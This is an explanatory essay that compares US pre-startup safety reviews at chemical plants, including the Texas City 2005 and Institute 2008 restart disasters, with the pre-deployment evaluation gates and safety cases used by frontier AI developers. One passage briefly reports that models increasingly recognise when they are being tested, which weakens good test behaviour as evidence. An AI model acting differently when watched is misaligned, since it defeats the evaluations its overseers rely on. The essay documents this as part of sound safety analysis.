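# Pre-startup safety reviews in hazardous industry and pre-deployment evaluation gates at AI developers

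## Approval before a hazardous start, at chemical plants and at AI developers

A chemical plant in the United States must complete a pre-startup safety review before it puts a hazardous chemical into new or significantly changed equipment. The reviewers confirm that the equipment is ready, that written operating procedures exist, that someone has analysed what could go wrong, and that the operators are trained. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have built up a comparable practice. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and then decide whether to release it. An evaluation gate is a point that a model may pass only after such tests and a decision to proceed.

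The law requires the plant review, whereas evaluation gates at AI developers began as company policy. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, the first developer tried out such a policy in September 2023, and twelve had published one by December 2025. In both settings, people decide whether to proceed before a dangerous step, and that decision is much less useful if the danger has already begun.

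### Why starting a plant is dangerous

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, defines startup in a safety digest as the planned series of steps that takes a process from rest to normal operation. A plant in normal operation mostly holds steady, and automatic controls correct small deviations. During startup, operators have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures in large equipment, while many activities go on at once and many automatic systems run under manual control (CSB, 2005).

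The condition of the plant makes this harder. *Startup Hazards* (2005), a one-page bulletin for plant workers from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists conditions they may find, such as empty feed tanks, manual valves in the wrong position, and new or modified equipment. The crew may have worked long hours during the shutdown and may be under pressure to resume production. A continuous plant, which runs for long periods without stopping, may start up so rarely that few of its staff have ever practised the steps, and written startup instructions are often inexact.

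A restart after an unplanned stop can involve even more unusual conditions, where a procedure written for an ordinary start is little help. One of the 1998 accidents in CSB's safety bulletin *Management of Change* followed a power failure at a unit where a furnace fed tarry oil into large drums. Power came back after two hours, but steam took another ten. By then the oil in the pipe between the furnace and a partly filled drum had cooled and started to solidify, and the operators could not get steam into the drum by the normal route.

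It is hard to say how much more dangerous startup is than normal operation. CSB's digest cites a CCPS finding that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations, but doesn't make clear whether that means per hour or in total. The figure comes from a 1995 guideline, which drew on a 1992 collection of large property losses. The digest also cites a 2010 study of refineries, which found that half of all incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events combined. An alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2021), warned of a disproportionate number of accidents during startup and other nonroutine operations, but it relied on CSB publications, including this digest.

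CCPS's own bulletin gives a much smaller figure of about 8 per cent, or three of the 38 major incidents that CSB had investigated since 1998. It counts only incidents during the startup of continuous equipment and leaves out startups of batch processes and maintenance after power failures, so it is not a fair total either. Those three incidents killed 22 people and injured more than 170, so the evidence that a startup can go very badly is firmer than any estimate of how often it does.

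A failed start can leave a hazard behind, as happened at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in March 2001. When workers tried to start the unit, mechanical trouble downstream of the reactor sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a catch tank. The plastic decomposed and gave off gas, which made it foam up into the connecting pipes. There it hardened and plugged the vent line, so pressure built up. Twelve hours after the attempted start, workers began to open the tank's cover. It blew off, and the hot plastic killed three of them. CSB found that the plant's studies of what could go wrong with the tank had been inadequate.

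A unit can also be dangerous while it is shut down. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been shut down for five weeks, and staff thought it was isolated. It still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating it. The chemical decomposed and the column exploded, injuring three workers.

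### Where the review sits in process safety management

Process safety management is the US system of rules for preventing catastrophic chemical releases. It applies to plants that hold at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical. The American Industrial Hygiene Association counts fourteen elements in it (AIHA, 2023), and three bear directly on startup: process hazard analysis, management of change and the pre-startup safety review. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, explains how they connect. A process hazard analysis is a structured study of what could go wrong in a process and which safeguards prevent it, done by a team in which at least one member must know the process. Management of change is the procedure for assessing and approving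 a change before anyone makes it. It covers everything except "replacement in kind", the swapping of a part for its equivalent, so it applies to control software revisions and temporary fixes. The pre-startup safety review draws on both. For a new process, the plant should already have acted on the hazard analysis, finished its drawings and procedures, and trained its staff. For a plant restarting after a shutdown, the employer must make sure that any changes went through management of change and that procedures and training reflect them.

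The review therefore depends heavily on other people's earlier work. Reviewers can find that a hazard analysis is missing or that nobody acted on its recommendations, but they are less able to notice that the analysis overlooked something, as at Augusta.

### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model also goes through a sequence of steps before customers see it, though the steps overlap more than those of a plant project. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research stage is long and includes several activities.

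Model development begins with pretraining, in which training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on web text with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluency, but at this stage it only predicts text and does not yet carry out tasks in the world.

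Reinforcement learning runs come after pretraining. In these runs, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or searching for an answer, and receives a reward when it succeeds. It often has software tools, so its output can be a command that a computer executes. These runs matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A model's abilities at the end of pretraining are therefore a poor guide to what it can do some months later.

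The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) details several reasons OpenAI gives for keeping models under strict control at this stage. The models have not finished the safety training and reviews required for public release. Researchers sometimes use them in larger arrangements than any customer would. OpenAI's example is 10,000 agents (copies of a model acting on their own) working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, a model also takes a great many actions that no person looks at individually.

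A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here mainly whether it can do dangerous things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's standard tests as proxies. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it, so OpenAI also consults experts and has people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. It treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompting or tools may bring out more. Unlike a chemical plant, a model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now do this more often, which makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence than it once was.

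METR found that AI developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently external testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

Internal deployment means making a model available for use only within the organisation that developed it. At OpenAI, 日本時事新聞 reports, employees then stop using the model in isolation and start using it for their ordinary work, and the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, the company tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and how easily staff can monitor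 it.

External deployment gives customers or the public access to the model. The number and variety of users and tasks increase sharply, and some users will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI runs more evaluations beforehand, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and continues to look for misuse after release. The company requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from one of its three stages to the next. Pretraining and reinforcement learning runs are part of the research stage, so they happen before the first of these moves.

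### Thresholds, decisions and safety cases

Most developers judge a model against a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI cannot release a model at the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For biology, High means that the model gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity.

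A capability threshold is harder to check than a threshold quantity of a chemical, because a plant can weigh what is in its tanks, while a developer has to infer an ability from tests that may miss it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule out that the model had the ability.

Test results hold back a model only if somebody acts on them. A go/no-go decision is the recorded decision, by named people, to proceed or to stop. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, staff also record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Policies differ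 on what a "no" would stop. METR counted nine developers with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, and the two groups are not identical.

Some developers and researchers want the decision to rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes evaluation reports and the findings of outside testers. The scope covers who has access to the model and allows for some later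 improvement through better prompting and further training. If the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case, much as a plant must reassess a process when it alters the equipment.

A checklist can be complete while the system is still dangerous. A safety case is meant to address this by assuming the system is unsafe and requiring the developer to argue otherwise. Critics reply that a persuasive document can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as something it is still working towards.

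That proposal would put a review well before release, but it is not the only option. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period that could delay external deployment, internal deployment or the training of later versions. The choice is simpler for a chemical plant because the hazard is a substance, and the review takes place before anyone lets it into the equipment. It is less clear which step in a model's life introduces the hazard.

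## The US rule on pre-startup safety review

The legal duty to hold a pre-startup safety review comes from title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 1910.119, paragraph (i), cited as 29 CFR 1910.119(i). The paragraph has two sentences in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's continuously updated online text. One states when an employer must perform a review, and the other lists four things the review must confirm before a highly hazardous chemical enters the process. The wording has hardly changed since OSHA published it in 1992.

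The rule is short because OSHA chose to prescribe results and leave most of the methods to employers. After a chemical release in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in 1985, the agency made special inspections in part of the chemical industry. It concluded that detailed technical standards would not ensure safety there and might keep the industry from changing its technology. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the Federal Register notice that issued the rule, gives this history. OSHA had proposed the rule in July 1990. Four months later, in the Clean Air Act Amendments, Congress required a rule of this kind that included pre-startup reviews.

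### When an employer must perform a review

An employer must perform a pre-startup safety review for every new facility, and for a modified facility if the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. The employer must keep this information in a written file that covers the process's chemical hazards, technology and equipment. The file includes piping diagrams, the largest amount of each chemical the plant intends to hold, safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the pressure relief systems.

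During the rulemaking, a few commenters objected to reviewing every modified facility, particularly after minor work. OSHA replied that it had never intended to require a review for slight modifications, and it added the word "significant" to make this clear. The resulting rule is narrower on its face than Congress's wording, "all newly installed or modified equipment".

A fairly small job can count as significant. OSHA gives an example in an enforcement directive that took effect in January 2024, which Alaska's workplace regulator adopted and reprinted in *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development, 2024). If a plant adds a spare pump alongside an existing one, the new pump needs its own pipes in and out, so the piping diagram changes and the employer must perform a review.

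The directive treats anything connected to an existing facility, or dependent on one, as a modification rather than a new facility. A new storage tank is a new facility only if it has no such connection and stands far enough away that an accident at one could not cause a release at the other. A new facility needs a full process hazard analysis before startup, while a modified one needs only the assessment that management of change requires.

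A replacement in kind, which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", is exempt from management of change. OSHA's example is a gasket, the seal between two sections of pipe. Fitting a new gasket that meets the original specification is a replacement in kind, but fitting one of a different material, shape or size is a change. The paragraph on pre-startup reviews does not contain this exemption, but a replacement in kind will not normally require a review either, because it does not usually alter the process safety information.

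OSHA does not require an employer to keep a management of change record showing that a replacement was in kind. If a maintenance manager wrongly classifies a new part as equivalent, the plant may skip both the assessment of the change and the pre-startup review.

### Threshold quantities

These requirements normally apply only at or above a threshold quantity, which an appendix to the rule sets at 1,500 pounds for chlorine, 100 pounds for phosgene and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. The general threshold for flammable gases and most flammable liquids is 10,000 pounds.

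The rule applies according to the amount of a chemical in the process at any one time, however unlikely a release may be. A plant that uses 20,000 pounds of chlorine a year but never holds more than 1,400 pounds has no federal duty under this rule to perform a review, although its chlorine is just as toxic. OSHA's guidance suggests that small businesses reduce their stocks below the threshold, which also limits the size of a possible accident. The employer must be able to show that the amount never reached the threshold.

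The rule treats connected vessels as a single process, along with separate vessels close enough to be involved in the same release. Closing a valve between two tanks is therefore not enough to bring a plant below the threshold. In the directive that the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development adopted, OSHA compares two pairs of adjacent, unconnected tanks, with 8,000 pounds in each tank. If the tanks contain propane, a leak from one could cause a fire or explosion that reaches the other, so OSHA adds the amounts together and the rule applies. If they contain ammonia, OSHA sees no reasonable way for a leak from one to cause a release from the other, so it counts them separately and neither reaches the threshold.

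Some exemptions have little to do with how dangerous the chemical is. The rule does not apply to retail facilities, oil and gas drilling, or remote facilities that are normally unoccupied. The rule does apply to distilleries, but OSHA does not currently enforce it there unless a process using alcohol has already caused an employee's death or a catastrophe.

### The four confirmations

Before the chemical enters the process, the review must confirm that construction and equipment match the design specifications. This check can reveal a missing valve or the wrong grade of steel, but not a poor design that the builders followed. To guard against poor design, the plant relies on its hazard analysis and on a separate duty to document that its equipment follows recognised good engineering practice.

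The review must also confirm that safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate. The paragraph does not define "adequate", but another part of the rule sets out what operating procedures must contain. These must cover each phase of operation, including the first startup, emergency shutdown and startup after a turnaround (a planned shutdown for maintenance). They must also give the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them and the steps for getting back within them. OSHA received no objections to the requirements on construction or procedures.

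The requirement on hazard analysis drew more comment. Some companies and trade groups could not tell whether the draft required a new analysis for every modified facility. OSHA had not intended this and rewrote the clause. Before a new facility starts up, it must have had a process hazard analysis, and the employer must have "resolved or implemented" the recommendations. A modified facility must instead meet the requirements for management of change, which cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.

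Other commenters argued that a plant should not have to carry out every recommendation before startup. OSHA agreed, writing that an employer must address or resolve all of them but need not always complete them by then, which is why the rule includes the word "resolved" as well as "implemented". In its 2024 directive, OSHA explains that an employer has resolved a recommendation from an accident investigation once it has adopted or justifiably declined it, and compares this to the rule for hazard analyses. Good reasons for declining include a factual error in the analysis or another measure that gives enough protection.

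This concession is sensible, since a recommendation to repaint a warning sign should not delay a plant's startup for a month. But it also lets a reviewer truthfully confirm that every recommendation has been resolved while some of the work remains undone, so the protection depends on how carefully someone has decided which work can wait.

Finally, every employee involved in operating the process must have completed training. The reviewer confirms that they have finished the training their employer considered sufficient, since OSHA set no minimum number of hours. During the rulemaking, one commenter called for at least 40 hours, and the Gas Processors Association replied that this would be far too much for a small, simple operation. The employer must record who was trained, when, and how it verified that they understood the training, but it can choose a written test, a demonstration on the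 job or some other method.

### How a plant runs the review

The rule does not describe how to conduct a review, so plants rely on industry guidance. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for performing effective pre-startup safety reviews* (2007) provides a book-length protocol for scheduling and carrying out reviews. Other organisations publish forms that a plant can adapt.

A review usually begins with choosing a team. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Prestart Safety Review* (2004) has spaces for the team leader's name, the equipment and the type of startup. A template from SafetyCulture, which supplies workplace inspection software, also lists the team members and the person responsible for each requirement. That person signs and dates the entry on completing it.

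The team then checks both the documents and the equipment. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) publishes a model procedure, written for an imaginary firm called Anychem, that requires a document review and verification in the field. The field check can reveal that a valve shown on a drawing was never installed. The document review can show whether the night shift has finished its training, which a walk along the pipe is unlikely to reveal. Some changes are not physical, such as a new setting for an automatic shutdown. For these, Anychem's reviewers examine how staff will make the change and what effect staff expect it to have.

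Anychem must hold its review before either hazardous chemicals or energy sources enter the facility, which is stricter than the federal rule. Electricity, steam or compressed gas can injure workers well before any listed chemical arrives.

Checklists make it harder to forget something, but they can become very long. One sample from AIChE has at least 99 items. Item 96 covers whether the building needs pest control, and item 99 covers whether anyone has identified a single point of failure, meaning one fault that could by itself make the system fail. A tired reviewer could give both items equally little attention. The Anychem procedure has short and long forms, and lets the team add questions about the particular process.

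The team will nearly always find unfinished work. A second AIChE checklist divides this into Category A, for items that the plant must complete before authorisation and startup, and Category B, for the rest. The form has signature lines for six functions, including engineering, operations, quality assurance, and environment, health and safety. By signing, each signatory accepts that the equipment is safe to start "with the exceptions noted".

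Choosing which category an item belongs in may be the most important judgement in the review. A faulty gas detector and an unpainted handrail can appear next to each other on a list of unfinished work. If the startup date is close, the team may be tempted to move the more difficult items into Category B.

### A new chlorine line

Suppose a factory disinfects its cooling water with chlorine from one-ton containers and wants to run a new pipe to a second cooling tower. Each container holds 2,000 pounds, which exceeds the 1,500-pound threshold, and OSHA's directive confirms that the rule covers such containers. The new pipe would be part of the covered process even if it held only a few pounds of chlorine at a time, because it connects to the container.

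The pipe also alters the piping diagram, so the factory must perform a review. Because this is a modified facility, the factory does not need a new process hazard analysis, but its engineers must follow the management of change procedure before construction. They might find that a leak near the second tower could drift towards an office. A separate chlorine store built well away from the old one would be a new facility and would need a full analysis.

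Once the pipe is in place, the crew can check it for leaks by filling it with water and raising the pressure. The federal rule allows this test before the review, because the review must be done before a highly hazardous chemical is introduced, and water is not one. According to *Pre Start Up Safety Review* (2016), a position paper from the insurance broker Marsh, a site may hold its review after such trials. For larger projects, Marsh recommends one review before the trials begin, another before the first startup and a third before the full handover to the operators.

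In this example, there is good reason to hold a review after the water test, because the test leaves the pipe wet. Moist chlorine corrodes steel, so the crew must drain the pipe and dry it thoroughly before any chlorine enters. A team that signed its checklist before the test would not have checked that the pipe was dry again before startup.

The trial with water can reveal a loose joint, but it will not show whether the gaskets can withstand chlorine or whether an operator knows what to do when a chlorine alarm sounds. For those questions, the reviewers have to compare the gaskets with the specification, read the emergency procedure and check the training records. They also walk the whole pipe with the drawing in hand. An unconnected chlorine detector at the second tower would belong in Category A, whereas a missing coat of paint on a pipe support could probably go into Category B. When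 the Category A items are complete and the signatures are in place, the operators can open the valve from the container.

### The EPA's parallel rule

The EPA has an almost identical requirement, 40 CFR 68.77. The current eCFR text has the same two triggers and four confirmations as OSHA's rule, but uses "stationary source" instead of "facility" and "regulated substances" instead of "highly hazardous chemicals". OSHA's rule exists to protect employees, while the EPA's is part of a wider programme for preventing accidental releases. A plant covered by both rules should be able to satisfy them with a single review.

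The two regimes differ more in the requirements around the review. Under the EPA's rules, for instance, a plant that has had a serious accidental release must have an outside party carry out its next compliance audit. The auditors must be impartial and may not take a job with the company for at least two years after submitting their report. A senior corporate officer must then certify the company's response under penalty of law. The EPA attaches none of these conditions to the pre-startup review, even though that review takes place before the danger is present.

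### What the rule leaves to the employer

Neither agency's paragraph on the review specifies who must sign it or what the reviewers must know, and neither requires a team. By contrast, OSHA's rule requires the process hazard analysis to be done by a team with expertise in engineering, operations and the method of analysis. The paragraph on pre-startup reviews also does not require the employer to write down the results. The signature lines on industry forms are good practice, but the paragraph does not require them.

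The rule therefore gives nobody in particular the right to refuse a startup. For a modification, the employer's management of change procedure must cover authorisation, but the employer decides who gives it. The rule is more specific about emergency shutdown, since the operating procedures must assign responsibility for it to qualified operators.

A plant doesn't need a regulator's approval either. OSHA states in a directive, which the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development adopted, that employers need not register covered facilities or notify the agency about them. An inspector may examine a review later, perhaps after an accident. The employer must also certify at least every three years that it has evaluated its own compliance, but a poor review could go unnoticed until that evaluation.

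The largest gap concerns restarts. The paragraph covers new facilities and significant modifications, so it does not plainly apply to a unit that has been idle for months or has had extensive maintenance using only equivalent parts. The rule does require written procedures for startup after a turnaround or an emergency shutdown. In non-mandatory guidance, OSHA also advises employers to re-examine outstanding recommendations from hazard analyses, audits and accident investigations before restarting.

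Industry practice is broader than the US rule. AIChE's *Introduction to Operational Readiness* recommends reviews for new processes and for processes that have been shut down, whether for modification or for other reasons. A conference paper, *Effective Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2021), describes tools that plants can scale to modifications of any size, changes in procedure and restarts after a turnaround. The difference matters because workers died at Texas City in 2005 and at Institute in 2008 when units were restarted with no review or an incomplete one.

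## Two restarts that killed workers: Texas City in 2005 and Institute in 2008

BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, had a broader restart rule than the federal one. Its policy called for a pre-startup safety review after every turnaround, which included any shutdown in which workers stopped the feed to part of a unit and prepared or opened the equipment for maintenance. The policy was still labeled "For Comment", but by March 2005 the refinery had applied it for two years, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the Chemical Safety Board's final report on the explosion there.

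The policy also specified who could refuse a startup. The operations superintendent had to lead a technical team in checking the unit's alarms, instruments, procedures and training. Someone had to confirm by signature that the operators had gone through the startup procedure and that all nonessential people had left the unit and neighbouring units. Senior managers, such as the refinery's operations manager and process safety manager, then had to sign the checklists and authorise the startup.

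On 23 March 2005, after a month of maintenance, workers restarted part of the Texas City refinery's isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. Nobody had carried out any step of the pre-startup safety review. The process safety coordinator for that area had not realised that the review policy applied.

### Texas City: starting with known faults

The main piece of equipment in the restart was a 170-foot distillation tower. The control room relied on a level transmitter to judge how much liquid the tower held, but it measured only the bottom nine feet. During the shutdown, operations staff reported that the transmitter gave inaccurate readings and that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to see through.

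Leaking valves had prevented repairs to either instrument while the unit was running. The maintenance crew replaced the valves, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter and put the job off until after the startup. On the AIChE checklist, that delay would have meant placing the tower's main level instrument in Category B, the list of work that can wait. Under BP's policy, a technical team and at least one senior manager should have had the chance to object.

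Other faults did not appear in the startup paperwork. A pressure control valve failed to move when operators tried it on 26 February and again on 22 March. They told a frontline supervisor, but nobody wrote a work order, and the same supervisor signed the startup procedure to confirm that all the control valves worked. Also on 22 March, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled that step as complete. On a supervisor's instructions, a trainee initialled the steps confirming that staffing was adequate and that any unsafe conditions had been corrected.

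At least one fault was unknown. The tower's second high-level alarm, which was independent of the transmitter, failed to sound when the night shift filled the tower past the alarm's set point, and nobody noticed the failure.

It is unclear who authorised the startup. The night shift began filling the tower and then stopped, leaving the day shift to continue. At an early meeting on 23 March, the shift director understood that the tower would not start that day, because the storage tanks for its products seemed to be full. That message never reached the operators, and a day supervisor told them to go ahead. The supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him. After the accident, no manager above the frontline supervisors acknowledged having authorised the startup.

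The operators had also misunderstood one another about which product to keep out of storage. The control room operator thought he had instructions not to send the tower's heavier product there, so he kept its outlet valve closed. His colleagues outside thought the instruction concerned the lighter product. Liquid flowed into the tower for about three hours with almost none leaving. By 1:04 p.m. it had reached 158 feet, while the transmitter showed 7.9 feet and falling.

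Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe meant for vapour. Its weight helped force open the relief valves, which emptied into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed and liquid shot out of the stack, forming a flammable cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers, none of whom had any part in the startup, and injured 180 other people, 66 of them seriously. All 15 who died were in or near temporary trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum.

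### Institute: an incomplete review

Bayer CropScience did hold a review before restarting its methomyl unit at Institute, West Virginia, in August 2008. Methomyl is an insecticide, and the plant also used it to make another insecticide, Larvin. Over the summer, Bayer had replaced the unit's computer control system and a corroded vessel called the residue treater. The Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), its final report on the accident, describes how the startup was supposed to work and how far the staff departed from that.

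The residue treater destroyed leftover methomyl in waste solvent so the plant could burn the solvent as boiler fuel. Operators were supposed to fill about 30 per cent of the vessel with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding methomyl. The hot solvent would then dilute the methomyl and break it down as fast as it arrived. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, and in a cold vessel it could build up and later break down all at once. To prevent this, interlocks (automatic safety controls) kept the feed valve shut until the temperature, pressure and circulation were right.

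The team reviewing the new vessel used an eight-page checklist. They answered "yes" to the question of whether operating procedures adequately covered the change, although the operators were using an unapproved draft that did not explain the new control system. A separate review of the control system recorded equipment checks as complete, but during the startup staff found that a valve on a solvent line was missing and another, on a cooling water line, was broken. Both faults contributed to excess methomyl in the liquid going to the treater.

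The team correctly marked "no" when asked whether the startup would have adequate technical support, and named two people to fix the problem, but set no date. The unit then started with no technical adviser on the night shift. Staff interviews indicated that the review had not directly involved operators or other specialists, who might have recognised some of the wrong answers.

Engineers had not confirmed that all the controls and instruments worked. Staff flushed other equipment with solvent but not the residue treater. Flushing the treater would have tested the instruments and left the vessel full of hot solvent. It should also have revealed that the steam valve for the treater's heater was closed, which investigators discovered only after the explosion. The unit's monitor for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient of methomyl, had stopped recording two weeks earlier.

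Computer programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock because the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some of them had done the same at earlier startups, but then they had fed methomyl into solvent that was already hot, and heat from the methomyl had raised the temperature the last few degrees. This time the vessel was nearly empty and had not been through the heating step.

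An operator opened the feed valve at about 4 a.m. on 28 August. Because of the faults upstream, the feed contained as much as 40 per cent methomyl, nearly twice what the designers had allowed for. Laboratory samples had shown that something was wrong, but the staff had not looked at the results. They had found no methomyl crystals in the centrifuge and assumed the unit was not yet making any. The night shift also failed to tell the day shift that the treater was in use.

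That evening the temperature in the treater began to rise, and the control room operator thought this meant the heater was working. When the pressure rose too, he suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look. The treater exploded at 10:33 p.m. One of the two men died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Six volunteer firefighters and two contractors were treated for possible chemical exposure.

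Debris struck a steel mesh shield around a tank that could hold about 37,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The tank was not damaged. The 5,700-pound treater flew in another direction, but the Chemical Safety Board calculated that if it had hit the top of the shield, it might have broken the tank's vent pipe and released methyl isocyanate.

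### Production pressure without a deadline

Bayer's management had set no deadline for the restart, but the plant was running short of the methomyl it needed to make Larvin, and world demand for Larvin had recently increased. The unit was also using up its fresh solvent, which pushed the operators to start the solvent recovery equipment, including the residue treater, as soon as possible. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week.

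At Institute, the Chemical Safety Board described staff who understood what the business needed and were looking forward to normal work after a long shutdown. Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion* called the startup premature and pressure to resume production a key factor, which is a reasonable summary but could suggest that a manager ordered the crew to hurry. The pressure was more explicit at Texas City, where supervisors twice cited lack of time as the reason for leaving instruments unrepaired or untested.

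Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer also abolished each unit's first-line supervisors, the people best placed to slow a startup, and replaced them with self-directed teams of operators. The methomyl team itself decided to start the unit while equipment, controls and procedures were unfinished. Afterwards, staff could not say who had decided to put methomyl into the empty, unheated vessel. Managers were so far from the daily work that they did not know some operators bypassed interlocks.

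### What a completed review would have caught

Clearing the area, the simplest item on the checklist, would probably have helped the most at Texas City. The tower might still have overflowed and the cloud exploded, but the 15 people who died would probably have been somewhere else. This precaution would have worked even if no reviewer had foreseen how the accident would happen.

It is less certain that a review would have prevented the overflow. A team that insisted on repairs could have delayed the startup until the transmitter worked and the technicians had tested every alarm. But the technicians had no written procedures for testing the unit's instruments, and they had probably miscalibrated the transmitter because their data sheet was out of date. If they had repaired it using the same data, it could have passed the review and still given the control room a false reading.

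The review was also unlikely to correct the drum and its open stack. A flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have been safer. BP's engineers had proposed connecting the drum to one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. The unit's hazard analyses in 1993, 1998 and 2003 covered the tower but did not identify that it could overfill and send liquid to the drum, and reviewers were unlikely to notice the omission.

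Some of the danger came from habits that did not appear in any document. In 15 of the unit's 19 startups over five years, including the last one, operators let the liquid rise above the transmitter's range because running the tower too low could damage the furnace. Managers still certified the written procedure as up to date every year. The control room operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. A good reviewer might have asked about the liquid level or the shifts, but the misunderstanding over the storage tanks arose on the morning of the startup, when a review would normally have been over.

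A thorough review at Institute would probably have prevented more of the causes, because many of the faults were physical and existed before the startup. A walk through the unit with the drawings should have revealed the missing valve. Testing the controls could have exposed the bypassed circulation interlock, and reading the procedure would have shown that it was a draft. In *CSB*, EHS Today's news report on the findings, Board chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso argued that full equipment checks and strict use of the startup procedures would have revealed several dangerous conditions.

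A review might have uncovered the habit of bypassing the temperature interlock if the reviewers had talked to the operators who knew that the heater was too weak. It still could not have guaranteed that an operator would leave the interlock on later that night. The plant's 2005 hazard analysis had assumed that operators followed the procedure and that the interlocks were always on. The analysis team covered 37 sections of a complicated process in 12 meeting days, and it judged that a high concentration of methomyl upstream of the treater would have "no consequence".

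### Skipping a review and signing an incomplete one

Because BP skipped the review at Texas City, the unfinished repairs never went to the managers whose approval its policy required. The review at Institute was incomplete, but its "yes" answers could reassure anyone who read the form. The evidence does not show that a bad review is worse than none, because even the poor review at Institute identified the lack of technical support, and a manager with the power to delay the startup could have acted on that finding.

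Both plants also had false records of completed work. At Texas City these were in the startup procedure, which the crew's own supervisors and a trainee had initialled. The Chemical Safety Board found a "check the box" mentality across the refinery, so a pre-startup review could have produced more false signatures. BP's policy offered some protection because it brought in a technical team and senior managers from outside the crew. That protection is easier to lose at a restart, when people may feel that they are only resuming familiar work. The same applies to AI evaluations that restart after a security fix, as happened in July 2026.

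### How often startups and reviews go wrong

Amoco, which owned Texas City before BP, analysed 15 years of operations in 1996 and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal operation, double the CCPS figure. The title of Amoco's memo on the analysis refers to incident rates, which suggests that Amoco allowed for the small share of time a unit spends starting up, but the finding covers only one company. BP inherited Amoco's guidelines, which recommended extra experienced staff for startups, but did not follow them in March 2005.

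Evidence on how often a poor pre-startup review contributes to an accident is limited. In its Institute report, the Chemical Safety Board listed ten of its investigations that had found failings in process safety management. Three found failings in the pre-startup review (Texas City, Institute and a 2001 accident at Motiva), nine in the hazard analysis, eight in management of change and six in operating procedures.

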